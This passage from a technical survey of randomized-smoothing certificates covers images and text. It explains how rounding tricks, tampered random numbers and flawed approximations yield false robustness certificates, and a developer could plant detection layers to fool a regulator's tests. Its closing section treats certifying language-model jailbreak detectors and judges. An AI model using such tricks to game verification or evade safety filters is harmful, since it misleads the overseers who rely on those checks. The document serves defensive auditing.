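Smoothing can also use randomness other than pixel noise. The patch defence described earlier covers stickers. For rotations, a system can randomize the angle. Because the angle is a single number, this avoids the problem of dimension, but the proof has to allow for the rounding and interpolation that occur when software rotates an image. Each certificate covers only its own perturbation set, so a system certified only against rotation has no guarantee against a sticker.

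Cullen, Montague and colleagues make a broader objection in a 2025 position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They argue that a certification scheme can flag an input as possibly vulnerable but can't detect whether anyone has attacked it. They also argue that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more security than they get.

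The first point can be partly answered. A certificate for the image that arrives also covers the original if the attacker's change is smaller than the radius, so the system doesn't need to detect whether an attack took place. But the certificate can't guarantee that the change is that small. A bank that reads photographed cheques would have to know that forgers change the image by less than 1.0 in ℓ2, and nothing about forgery suggests that they would. The objection about users' expectations is harder to answer, because a reader who sees "certified at radius 1.0" is unlikely to realize that, on a full-size photograph, the certificate doesn't cover changing every pixel value by one level.

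## Checking that a reported certificate is valid

The radius theorem is about exact Gaussian noise and mathematical functions, but a reported certificate comes from a computer program. The theorem takes four things for granted:

- The noise values are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with the stated σ, and σ is the same around x + δ as around x.
- The arithmetic is exact.
- The base classifier's answer depends only on the current noisy copy, not on earlier calls.
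- The number that goes into the formula is a lower bound on the classifier's true p_A.

A program can break any of these conditions and still return a radius. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a function that breaks the third by returning class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. With 100,100 calls per image, CERTIFY would certify the first ten images as class 0 and every later one as class 1, all with large radii, even if the images were identical.

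### A one-line function with a false certificate

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about seven in single precision) and round off the rest. Voráček and Hein used this rounding to construct a base classifier whose input is a single number. Let a = 210/255, the value of a pixel at level 210. The classifier returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

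and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds, but on a computer rounding can make it fail.

They smoothed this function with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100,000 noisy copies. At x = a, every copy got class 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a p_low of 0.994 and a certified radius of 1.26, while the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is tighter but less simple, gives a radius of 1.9. But at x = 0, which is 0.82 away and so inside both radii, 46% of the copies got class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there.

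### How rounding reveals the original input

The function tests whether a noisy value could have come from a. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a is 0.824. Noise values near −0.82 are multiples of 0.001, so adding one of them to a also gives a multiple of 0.001. For example, adding −0.823 to a gives 0.001. A noisy copy of 0 equals the noise value, which could be 0.00123, and that could not have come from a.

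The value 0.001 passes the test. For 0.00123, the computer subtracts 0.824 to get −0.82277 and rounds this to −0.823. It then adds 0.824 and gets 0.001 instead of 0.00123. The extra digits show that 0.00123 did not come from a.

The radius theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ. Rounding removes only part of that overlap for a single number, but an image has thousands of numbers, and a classifier can test them all. Voráček and Hein found that at σ = 1, for every pixel level from 5 up, there is another level at most two steps away that could have produced less than 99% of the same noisy values. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are that bright and each is changed to such a level, the chance that the altered image could have produced a random noisy copy of the original is at most 0.99^1536, or about one in five million. In exact arithmetic,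 the noisy copies of the two images would overlap by at least 82%.

### False certificates on CIFAR-10

To attack whole images, Voráček and Hein built a classifier that stores an image, applies the one-line test to all 3,072 values, and returns 1 only if every value passes. At σ = 1 this certifies the stored image at radius 3.81, the maximum possible with 100,000 votes. They then raised 512 randomly chosen values by one level each, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.09. For every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, at most 20% of the noisy copies of the altered image passed.

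They also built a classifier that stores 1,000 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. If a noisy copy matches a stored image, the classifier returns that image's correct class. Otherwise its answer depends only on whether the first colour value is above or below the midpoint. Standard smoothing certifies all 1,000 images at radius 3, yet each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The attacker moves the first value by 240 levels and lowers all the others by one level, which breaks the match.

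Ordinary linear and ReLU layers can do the matching, so a dishonest company could add it to a normal network before a regulator tests the network on a known set of images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars that were built to detect laboratory emissions tests.

### Restoring soundness

One possible fix is to treat the rounding error as a tiny attack and prove that f is robust to it. The error is only about 10⁻⁸ in single precision (10⁻⁴ in half precision), but the computable Lipschitz bounds for these networks are around 10³⁰ or higher, which is far too large for such a proof.

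Voráček and Hein instead round each noisy value to a whole pixel level before the classifier receives it, which removes the revealing digits. This rounding counts as part of f, so the theorem still applies. But the software that generates Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors, so they avoid it altogether:

1. For each pixel level, compute the probability that a noisy value would round to it, using high-precision arithmetic.
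2. Store these probabilities in a table.
3. For each value in each noisy copy, draw a random 64-bit integer and use the table to convert it into a level.

The procedure assumes only a supply of fair coin tosses. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the table gives the right level for every value with probability at least 99.9996%. The program can also detect the rare borderline draws and count them as votes against the class.

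On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and on ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, 8.67 instead of 8.65. These times depend on drawing the noise once and reusing it for the whole test set. Drawing fresh noise for each image raised them to 32 and 129 seconds. Reusing the noise doesn't change each certificate's failure probability, but one unlucky draw can invalidate many certificates at once. Reuse is also unsuitable for a live service, where an attacker might learn the noise.

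With the corrected procedure, the one-line function gets a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the point at 0.82. The correction made no substantial difference for ordinary classifiers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, it raised or lowered the certified accuracy of several existing ResNets by at most one percentage point at any radius, so published results are probably about right. The false certificates come from classifiers designed to exploit rounding, so the correction matters most when the developer has a reason to cheat.

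Deterministic certificates have rounding problems too. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked linear classifiers of handwritten digits, for which a simple formula gives the exact radius. They found adversarial examples just inside the computed radius for up to 23% of images. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on each perturbation's size instead of the rounded value, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%. They propose computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit through every calculation, and reporting the lower limit.

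Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21% against smoothed classifiers. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this and suspect that many of the successes were luck. The attack took a plain majority vote as the classifier's answer and tried 1,000 perturbations per image, so some votes could go wrong by chance. Using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 reduced the highest success rate to under 5%, which fits this explanation.

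### Random numbers of poor quality

Even the corrected procedure needs good random numbers. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied an attacker who can tamper with the random-number generator. Small changes to its output made some certified radii far too large, by a factor of 81 in the worst case, with little effect on accuracy. Their setup cannot return a radius above 0.80, so the correct radius for that worst-case image was at most 0.01.

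Standard randomness tests at their default settings can miss this kind of tampering. NIST, the US standards institute, designed them for cryptography, where the main danger is that an attacker can predict the numbers, but smoothing also needs the noise to have the right distribution. Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend testing a large sample of the Gaussian values themselves. They also recommend using several tests, because no single test reliably detected every attack.

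### Noise that changes with the input

Choosing σ separately for each image can break the first condition. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods of this kind lacked a valid proof. They also calculated how much σ can vary under the usual worst-case argument. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, the argument cannot certify a neighbouring point whose σ is more than 4.7% smaller. For ImageNet the limit is 0.6%.

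These limits are this strict because the length of the noise vector depends so closely on σ. On CIFAR-10 the length is about 55σ and typically varies by only 0.7σ, so a 5% change in σ shifts it by about four times its usual variation. A worst-case classifier could return one class for longer vectors and another for shorter ones.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids these limits by certifying the choice of σ as well as the class. Its proof adds the two failure probabilities. Some earlier methods instead kept σ constant around each test image by storing regions of input space during testing, so their certificates depend on which images the system had processed before.

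### An approximation in place of the vote

The fourth condition, a bound on the true p_A, fails in a method from April 2026. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the thousands of noisy runs with a calculation:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small changes in each pixel.
2. Treat this response as linear, so that Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian variation in the class scores. Add some variation for uncertainty about the final layer's weights.
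3. Approximate the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and put the Clopper-Pearson bound for that share into the usual radius formula.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent at σ = 0.5, and the time per image.

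| Method | Network's training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Without noise | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 s |
| Laplace-bridged | Without noise | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 s |
| Sampling | With noise | 63.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 s |

The first two rows imply conflicting values of p_A. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 84%. With 100,000 votes, the lower bound from sampling is about 0.4 percentage points below an observed share near 84%. The correct class reached the required share on 0.8% of images, but the approximation estimates that it did so on 81.1%. If both methods used the same network and test images, as the comparison implies, the approximation overstates p_A on about 80% of the images.

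The theorem derives the radius from the true p_A, which is too low on these images to support the reported radius. Some of the images may still have no adversarial examples within that radius, because g can be more robust than the theorem can guarantee from its votes.

The error probably comes from step 2. The derivation assumes a small noise vector, but at σ = 0.5 the vector is about 28 long on a CIFAR-10 image. A linear approximation also gives the noisy copies the same average scores as the clean image, so it can't represent noise that pushes most copies towards one wrong class.

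A one-dimensional example shows that the linear approximation can certify the wrong class. Suppose a classifier returns class A when 1 − 10x² is positive and class B otherwise. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the linear approximation predicts that noise has no effect. If we ignore the uncertainty about the weights, A gets all 100,000 votes and a certified radius of 1.9 at σ = 0.5. But the actual classifier returns A only within 0.32 of zero, and the noise stays in that range only 47% of the time, so B wins the true vote.

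The paper's theorem about approximation error covers only step 3. It bounds the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the class probabilities that Gaussian scores would produce. The theorem assumes that the scores vary little, and its bound contains a constant that the method never computes. The paper does not bound the difference between the real network's scores and the Gaussian ones. The Clopper-Pearson bound in step 4 covers only the error from drawing a limited number of Dirichlet samples, so drawing more samples does not reduce the error from either approximation.

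A valid version would need a proven limit d on the difference between the approximate vote share and the real one, and would use p_low − d in the formula. This could shrink the radius a lot. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the paper's theorem uses to measure the difference, were at most 0.02 for the whole approximation, Pinsker's inequality would give d = 0.10. A share of 99% would then count as 89%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 would fall from 1.16 to 0.61.

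Noise training gives another reason to doubt the Laplace-bridged certificates. It raises the sampling result at radius 0.5 from 0.8% to 41.4%, because the network classifies more noisy copies correctly. A method that measured p_A should improve when p_A rises, but the Laplace-bridged results get slightly worse on noise-trained networks. The developers attribute this to noise training spreading out the scores, which makes the approximation less accurate and more conservative.

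The developers are addressing a real problem, because sampling is too slow for small devices that must certify decisions on the spot, and it usually requires a network trained on noise, which can lower ordinary accuracy. On a Raspberry Pi 4, their method certified an image in 1.4 seconds, compared with 691 seconds for sampling. They argue that the approximation is accurate when the scores vary little, and that such cases dominate certification. The method might be useful for choosing which images to sample in full. But its radii have no formal guarantees, even though the developers criticize a rival method, which predicts vote counts with a second model, for "lacking formal guarantees".

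### Questions to ask of a certificate

Some of these questions can be answered from a paper's description of its method, while others require access to the code or the model.

| Question | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Did the votes come from the model itself? | A formula or a second model supplies p_A without a proven limit on its error, or 1,000 real noisy runs give a much lower share than the radius requires. |
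| Did the final count use fresh votes? | The same votes picked the class and bounded its share. |
| Are there enough votes for the radius? | With the Clopper-Pearson bound, a radius exceeds the ceiling, such as 3.81σ for 100,000 votes at α = 0.001. |
| Does every noisy copy count? | The program discards some copies and divides by the number left, without a proof that allows this. |
| Is σ the same for neighbouring inputs? | The system chooses σ for each image without proving that the choice stays constant nearby. |
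| Is the classifier independent of earlier calls? | Shuffling the test images changes the certificates by more than sampling error. |
| Does the noise have the stated distribution? | The noise values fail tests for a Gaussian distribution, or the results change with a different random-number generator. |
| Could rounding affect the votes? | The radii shrink sharply when the tester uses the corrected procedure of Voráček and Hein. |
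| Does the radius apply to the original image? | The system enlarges, rescales or otherwise alters the image before adding noise, and nobody has converted the radius. |
| Does the guarantee hold for each input? | The stated error rate is an average over many inputs. |
| Is the system in use the one that the certificate covers? | It runs the model once on the clean image, or votes with a different σ. |
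| Does the certificate survive an attack? | A perturbation inside the radius makes another class win by a statistically clear margin on fresh noisy copies. |

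## Smoothing text

Gaussian noise works on images because a pixel value can rise by 0.01 and still be a pixel value. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because a language model reads it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The tokens are numbered in an arbitrary order, so adding 0.3 to token 4,812 doesn't give a token, and adding 1 gives an unrelated one.

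The size of a change is also harder to define. Changing one word turns "the drug is now safe" into "the drug is not safe". Inserting "really" into "I did not like it" hardly affects the meaning, but it shifts every later word by one place, so almost no words match when the two sentences are compared position by position. Certificates for text therefore usually measure a change by the number of edits, and they differ in which edits they allow.

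### Noise on the word vectors

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called a word vector, or embedding. A developer could add Gaussian noise to these vectors, and the usual theorem would give a certified ℓ2 radius. But this radius is a distance between vectors, while an attacker changes whole words. If the word nearest to "good" is 0.8 away, a radius of 0.5 covers no replacement of "good". A radius of 1.2 covers two replacements of that size, which have a combined ℓ2 distance of 1.13, but not three, which have a combined distance of 1.39.

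An insertion is worse because it changes the vector at nearly every later position. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that certificates in embedding space typically do not cover even one insertion or deletion. Smoothing in embedding space also requires access to the model's internals, but commercial services usually accept only text. Most smoothing methods for text therefore randomize the words themselves.

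### The masking certificate

The simplest smoothing kernel replaces each token with a blank independently with probability β. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens with any others.

1. With probability β^d, the blanks hide all d changed positions. The masked versions of the original and the altered text are then identical, so f gives the same answer to both.
2. Otherwise at least one changed token is visible, and f might do anything.
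3. The vote share of the top class therefore falls by at most 1 − β^d, and the class keeps its majority if p_A − (1 − β^d) is more than one half.

The table gives the share of votes (%) that the top class is sure to keep when it starts with 99%.

| β | 1 token changed | 3 tokens | 6 tokens | Tokens certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 25.2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 89.0 | 71.9 | 52.1 | 6 |

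*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound from the Neyman-Pearson argument and shows that no better bound is possible from p_A alone. The worst-case classifier returns the top class whenever its input contains an original word that the attacker will replace.

A more decisive vote helps much less than it does with Gaussian noise. Even if every vote agrees, β^d has to exceed one half, so β = 0.9 never certifies more than six changes. Solving the condition in step 3 for d gives the radius, which is the largest whole number below ln(1.5 − p_A)/ln β. This formula exists because the likelihood ratio for masking takes only the values 0 and 1. Discrete noise has no general formula of this kind. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*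 that its likelihood ratio takes only isolated values, so there is no smooth curve to invert, unlike with Gaussian noise. For more complicated kernels, the analyst tries d = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the bound fails.

### What is left of a masked sentence

Masking 90% of the words removes most of what a reader would use. Take a 20-word review: "The acting is wooden, the plot makes no sense, and I still left the cinema happier than I had arrived." Three typical masked copies are

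> □ □ □ □ □ plot □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ than □ □ □
>
> □ □ □ wooden □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ the □ □ □ □ □ □
>
> □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ I □ □ □ □ happier □ □ □ □

The first copy gives no indication of the reviewer's opinion, the second suggests a bad review, and the third suggests a good one. About 12% of copies have no words left. No classifier could win 99% of the votes on such copies by relying on the words that remain.

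Masking works better on long texts because more words stay visible at a given masking rate. If k of n words stay visible on average, masking can certify at most about 0.69·n/k changes. For a classifier that needs about 23 visible words, this limit is 6 changes in a 231-word review and 13 in one twice as long, or roughly 3% of the words in both cases.

A large certified radius would be a flaw for a short text. A certificate against any one-word change to "I loved this film" also covers "I hated this film", so the classifier would have to mislabel one of them. Long reviews usually repeat their evidence, so changing a few words rarely changes the correct label.

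### A shortcut that breaks the proof

RanMASK, a method from 2021, applies masking to text classifiers. It blanks out a fixed number of words instead of deciding separately for each one. If k of n words stay visible, the vote falls by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With 90% masked and 99% of the votes, this certifies six changes in a 200-word text and five in a 20-word one.

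RanMASK also multiplies Δ by a factor below 1. The exact loss depends on the probability that f returns the top class when a changed word is visible. Earlier work on images assumed the worst case, in which this probability is 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* that RanMASK approximates it by the class's overall vote share. That would be right if the visibility of the changed words did not affect the answer, but an attacker will pick the words that affect it most.

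Suppose a system masks 60% of words, and f returns "positive" on every copy that shows "happier" and on 80% of the copies that hide it. The overall share of "positive" is 88%. The strict bound is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48, which is below one half and certifies nothing. The shortcut gives 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.40 ≈ 0.53, which certifies one change. But if an attacker replaces "happier" with a word that makes f return "negative" whenever it is visible, the share of "positive" falls to 80% of 60%, or 48%, and the prediction changes. Radii computed with the shortcut are therefore estimates, although the two bounds nearly agree when the vote is close to unanimous.

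### Replacing words with synonyms

In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) limit the attacker to synonyms but allow every word to be changed at once. Two words count as synonyms if their word vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. They first adjusted the vectors to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms apart.

The smoothed classifier takes a vote over random copies of the text. In each copy, every word is replaced with a random draw from a pool of up to 100 words, the closest of those linked to it by a chain of synonyms. A word's overlap is the smallest share of its pool that also belongs to the pool of one of its synonyms. The product of all the words' overlaps is O, and no allowed attack can change any class's vote share by more than 1 − O. If a review has ten words with overlap 0.97 and the rest have overlap 1, O is 0.74, and a class with 80% of the votes keeps at least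 54%. If the ten overlaps are 0.90 instead, O falls to 0.35, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction.

The proof assumes that synonyms have pools of equal size, and the construction ensures this. Synonyms belong to the same network of chains, so either both pools contain the whole network or both stop at 100 words. If both contain the whole network, they are identical and the overlap is 1. The random replacement then has the same distribution whichever synonym the attacker chose, so a certificate can cover changes to all the words of a text.

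On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, a fine-tuned BERT model reached 87.35% certified accuracy with 5,000 random copies per review. A smaller convolutional network reached 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the better of two methods based on interval bounds. That gap is little larger than the sampling error on 1,250 reviews, but the gap on Amazon reviews was clearer, at 24.92% against 14.00%. Certified accuracy also depended heavily on pool size. For the convolutional network on IMDB, it was 65.6% with pools of 20 words, 81.2% with pools of 100, and 65.1% with pools of 1,000, because ordinary accuracy had dropped to 67.5% at that largest size.

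These certificates cover only the listed synonyms. If an attacker types "excelent", a misspelling that is on no list, its pool shares no words with the pool of "excellent", so the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker who uses a different synonym list can cause the same problem. Ye and colleagues report that one attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT model from 91% to 20.1%, and argue that their model must keep at least 87.35% accuracy against it. This follows only if every word the attack substitutes is on their list. They leave attacks that use unlisted words to future work, and suggest adding an unknown-word token to every synonym set as a first attempt.

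*Text-CRS* (2023) objects that drawing all synonyms with equal probability is unrealistic, since "excellent" and "admirable" are not equally close to "good". It draws closer synonyms more often, but its synonym certificate still needs a list of synonyms.

### Replacing words at random

Uniform replacement needs no list of substitutes, because it swaps each token, with probability β, for another drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. As with masking, the perturbation set contains every substitution of up to d tokens. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same β and p_A, uniform replacement certifies at least as many changes as masking if β is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size.

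Uniform replacement's advantage over masking comes from noise that happens to make the original and altered texts identical without hiding the change. This happens often when the vocabulary is small. DNA has four letters, so with β = 0.6, each of the three other letters replaces the original with probability 0.2. If the top class has 99% of the votes and an attacker changes one letter, the class keeps at least 98%. Masking at the same β guarantees only 59%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random draw almost never picks the attacker's word, so uniform replacement also guarantees only 59%.

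For ordinary language, then, the two kernels give nearly the same certificate from the same vote. In practice the vote may differ, because a blank marks a missing word, while a random word looks like part of the text. Chen and colleagues tested both kernels on filters for harmful prompts. On short prompts with β = 0.1, the average radii differed by less than 0.3 tokens for each of four models, but with heavier noise or longer prompts, the average radius for masking was sometimes almost a whole token larger.

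### Deleting words, and counting insertions

Masking leaves a blank where each hidden word was, so an inserted word still shifts everything after it. Random deletion removes words and closes the gaps. If it removes the inserted word, the remaining text could just as well have come from the original.

This makes it possible to certify an edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. RS-Del, published in 2023 by several of the researchers behind *AdaptDel*, deletes each element of a sequence with a fixed probability. Write β for this probability. Apart from a negligible rounding term, the formula that Huang and colleagues restate guarantees the top class at least these shares of the votes:

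- p_A − (1 − β^d) after d substitutions, the same as for masking;
- β^d · p_A after d insertions;
- 1 − (1 − p_A)/β^d after d deletions.

With β = 0.9 and p_A = 0.99, the predicted class stays the same under any six edits, or any 37 if the attacker only deletes. Deletions do so little harm because the defender's noise already produces the same shortened texts, so the vote already includes f's outputs on many of them.

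A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length but doesn't use the redundancy of longer ones. AdaptDel raises the rate with length to keep about the same number of words. On IMDB, it keeps about 23 words of any longer-than-average review and deletes at least 90% of a shorter one. It deletes 95% of the words in a 460-word review, which raises the largest certifiable number of substitutions from 6 to 13.

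The attacker can now influence the noise, since inserting a word lengthens the text and so raises the deletion rate. For the 460-word review, one insertion raises it from 95.00% to 95.01%. The proof allows for this by grouping the random copies by the number of words left and assuming the worst classifier consistent with the votes. The program then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius. This weakens the certificate only a little, because texts a few edits apart have almost the same length. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group.

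Huang and colleagues compared these methods with masking and with CERT-ED, a fixed-rate deletion method from 2024. They fine-tuned the same language model, RoBERTa, on each kind of noise and used 5,000 copies per text with α = 0.05. The radius is the average number of certified word edits, counting misclassified texts as zero. SpamAssassin is a collection of emails labelled as spam or not spam.

| Method | Edits covered | IMDB accuracy | IMDB radius | SpamAssassin accuracy | SpamAssassin radius |
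|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | None | 93.48% | – | 98.02% | – |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | Substitutions | 86.87% | 2.33 | 97.65% | 5.09 |
| CERT-ED, 90% deleted | All three | 88.26% | 2.35 | 97.81% | 5.03 |
| AdaptDel, at least 90% deleted | All three | 87.99% | 2.86 | 97.73% | 6.25 |
| AdaptDel+ | All three | 88.06% | 2.77 | 96.93% | 12.35 |

Fixed-rate deletion matches masking almost exactly and also covers insertions and deletions. It is faster too, because the model processes only the remaining words. Certifying an IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with masking, 3.3 with fixed-rate deletion and 2.9 with AdaptDel.

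On SpamAssassin, both fixed-rate methods certify about five edits on average and can't certify more than six. Adapting the deletion rate to the email's length raises the average radius by about a quarter. AdaptDel+ reaches 12.35, but most of that increase probably comes from deleting more words, since plain AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 95% certifies 11.58 edits on the same emails, at 97.69% accuracy.

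Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts a certificate covers rises by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by around a million, because it can occur at many positions and use any word. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude is thus about five more edits.

How much text a classifier can do without depends on the task. Raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% lowers accuracy by less than half a point on spam detection, where a few words are often enough to classify a message. On IMDB, accuracy drops by 9 points and the certified radius grows from 0.34 to 4.26. On Yelp reviews, where the classifier must distinguish five star ratings, accuracy drops from 67.9% to 48.4% and the radius reaches only 1.41.

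SAFER's 87.35% on IMDB is not comparable with these results because SAFER certifies against an attacker who may change every word, but only to a listed synonym. AdaptDel's attacker may write anything but is limited to about three edits, so neither certificate implies the other. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for the attacks of interest, which preserve meaning.

### Filling the blanks with a language model

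The classifiers in the table needed fine-tuning on damaged text. For images, denoised smoothing avoids this with a separate denoiser. A large language model can both restore the damaged text and classify it, since predicting missing words is close to its training task.

Zhang and colleagues call this self-denoising. They mask random words, then have the same model complete the sentence and classify the result. Each copy needs an additional model run, but no training. They tested the method with Alpaca, an open language model, on SST-2 (short film-review sentences) and AG News (news articles in four topics). Certified accuracy against changes to 5% of the words, or one word in a 20-word sentence, was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These are probably relative gains, because their other percentages are.

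Without an attack, the self-denoised model was 90.0% accurate on SST-2, compared with 89.0% for the unsmoothed model and 84.0% for masking alone. The DeepWordBug attack, limited to 10% of the words, reduced accuracy to 52.0% for the unsmoothed model and 64.5% for the self-denoised one.

The masking proof covers this pipeline because the denoiser, like an image denoiser, counts as part of f. It receives only the masked text, so its input is the same for the original and the altered text whenever the blanks hide all the changed words. The proof of the published radii still has a gap, because Zhang and colleagues follow RanMASK's certification procedure, including its shortcut. Setting the factor back to 1 would close this gap without new model runs.

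Filling in the blanks also helps less than the method's name suggests. When few words remain, the model fills the blanks in ways that change the sentence's meaning, so at high masking rates the method removes them instead. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) makes this switch at a masking rate of 60%. At rates up to 60%, the masking bound can certify at most one changed word, even if the vote is unanimous. Any larger certificate therefore requires a rate at which the method removes the blanks, which is almost the same as random deletion. If the method hid each word independently, the edit-distance certificate would apply and would also cover insertions and deletions.

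### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to make denoising cheaper and more faithful to the original meaning. Their system

1. asks a language model to rank the words by importance, and keeps only the most important ones;
2. masks random words in the shortened text and fills each blank with a synonym, taken from a dictionary database and from nearby word vectors;
3. groups the resulting copies by meaning and keeps the largest group;
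4. has a language model classify the copies in that group, and takes the majority answer;
5. computes a radius from the vote shares within the group.

The table gives the average radius in words, with ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per text. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
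| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT also ran about 6.8 times faster than self-denoising, mainly because looking up a synonym takes far less time than generating one with a language model. But for four reasons, CluCERT's radii do not certify the texts that users submit.

The first step shortens the text before any noise is added. Wang and colleagues compute the radius on the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text. A single edit there could change the ranking, and therefore several of the words that are kept. The two baselines in the table use the same shortening step, so their radii have the same limitation.

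The fill-ins also reveal the hidden words. The proof requires two texts to become identical once the blanks hide every difference between them. If an attacker replaces "happier" with "sadder", the blank hides the change, but the system then fills it with a synonym of "happier" in one text and of "sadder" in the other, so the texts still differ.

Dropping the smaller groups before counting is the error Khilji and colleagues identified for images. The radius formula multiplies the loss by a factor. Wang and colleagues approximate this factor by the vote share, as RanMASK does, and state that the approximation assumes independence.

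CluCERT did better in the attack tests, which don't rely on the proof. With the open model Vicuna on SST-2, the TextBugger attack succeeded against 41.3% of texts under CluCERT, compared with 44.6% under self-denoising and 52.3% under RanMASK.

A valid version would mask the full text before shortening it, so that the shortening is part of f. It would choose each fill-in from the visible words alone, judge every copy separately, count rejected copies as votes against the class, and set the factor to 1. The developer would also have to either drop the lookup of synonyms for the hidden word, which provides most of the speed, or replace the masking proof with one based on overlapping pools, as in SAFER, and accept a guarantee limited to listed synonyms.

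## Certifying the safety decisions of language models

The classifiers in the previous section choose among a few fixed labels. A chatbot writes free text, which has to be turned into votes before smoothing can count it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens. If each were its own class, two answers that differ only by a comma would be votes for different classes, and hardly any answer would win a majority.

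### Turning an answer into a vote

The usual solution is to certify a safety decision instead of the text itself. The main worry is jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Chen and colleagues, whose masking bound appeared in the previous section, certify a detector that labels the prompt harmful or harmless. Seferis and colleagues let the model answer, then have a second model, the judge, label the answer. They also describe two other ways to avoid certifying the text itself. A robot's controller can choose by vote from a short list of commands, and a judge can group answers that mean the same thing.

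The grouping version compares each new answer with the ones before it, so a vote can depend on earlier votes, which the radius theorem doesn't allow. To avoid this, one could choose a reference answer from a first sample and then count how many fresh answers match it.

A certificate for "harmless" covers only that label. Within the certified radius, a correct answer may become false, or a useful answer may become a refusal, as long as the judge still labels most answers harmless. A certificate for a prompt detector doesn't cover what the model writes after a prompt passes the detector.

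The judge can also be wrong. Sampling measures q, the share of answers that the judge calls harmless, which may differ from p, the share that really are. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge mislabels both kinds of answer at the same rate ε, below one half. Then

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

which is never smaller than q when q is above one half. They conclude that one can safely ignore the judge's errors. But this depends on the symmetry. If the judge never flags a harmless answer but misses a share m of the harmful ones, then p = (q − m)/(1 − m), which is smaller than q. For a judge that misses half of the harmful answers, a measured 80% means a true 60%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.42 to 0.13. Near-unanimous votes suffer less, since 99% becomes 98% and the radius falls from 1.16 to 1.03.

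### The certificate as a knapsack problem

Certifying a text decision requires knowing how far the vote can shift when an attacker changes d tokens. Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, which involves packing items with different weights and values into a bag. The items are all the texts that the noise could produce. An item's weight is the probability that the noise produces it from the original prompt, and its value is the same probability for the changed prompt.

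The packed items are the texts that the detector flags as harmful. Their total weight must equal p_A, the share of noisy copies of the original text that the detector flags. The lowest total value of any such packing is the smallest share of noisy copies of the changed text that any detector with the same p_A could flag.

We find it by sorting the texts by the ratio of value to weight and packing the lowest ratios first. These texts are common under the original prompt and rare under the changed one, so flags placed on them lose the largest share of their probability when the prompt changes. This is the Neyman-Pearson argument from the Gaussian proof, applied to a list of texts.

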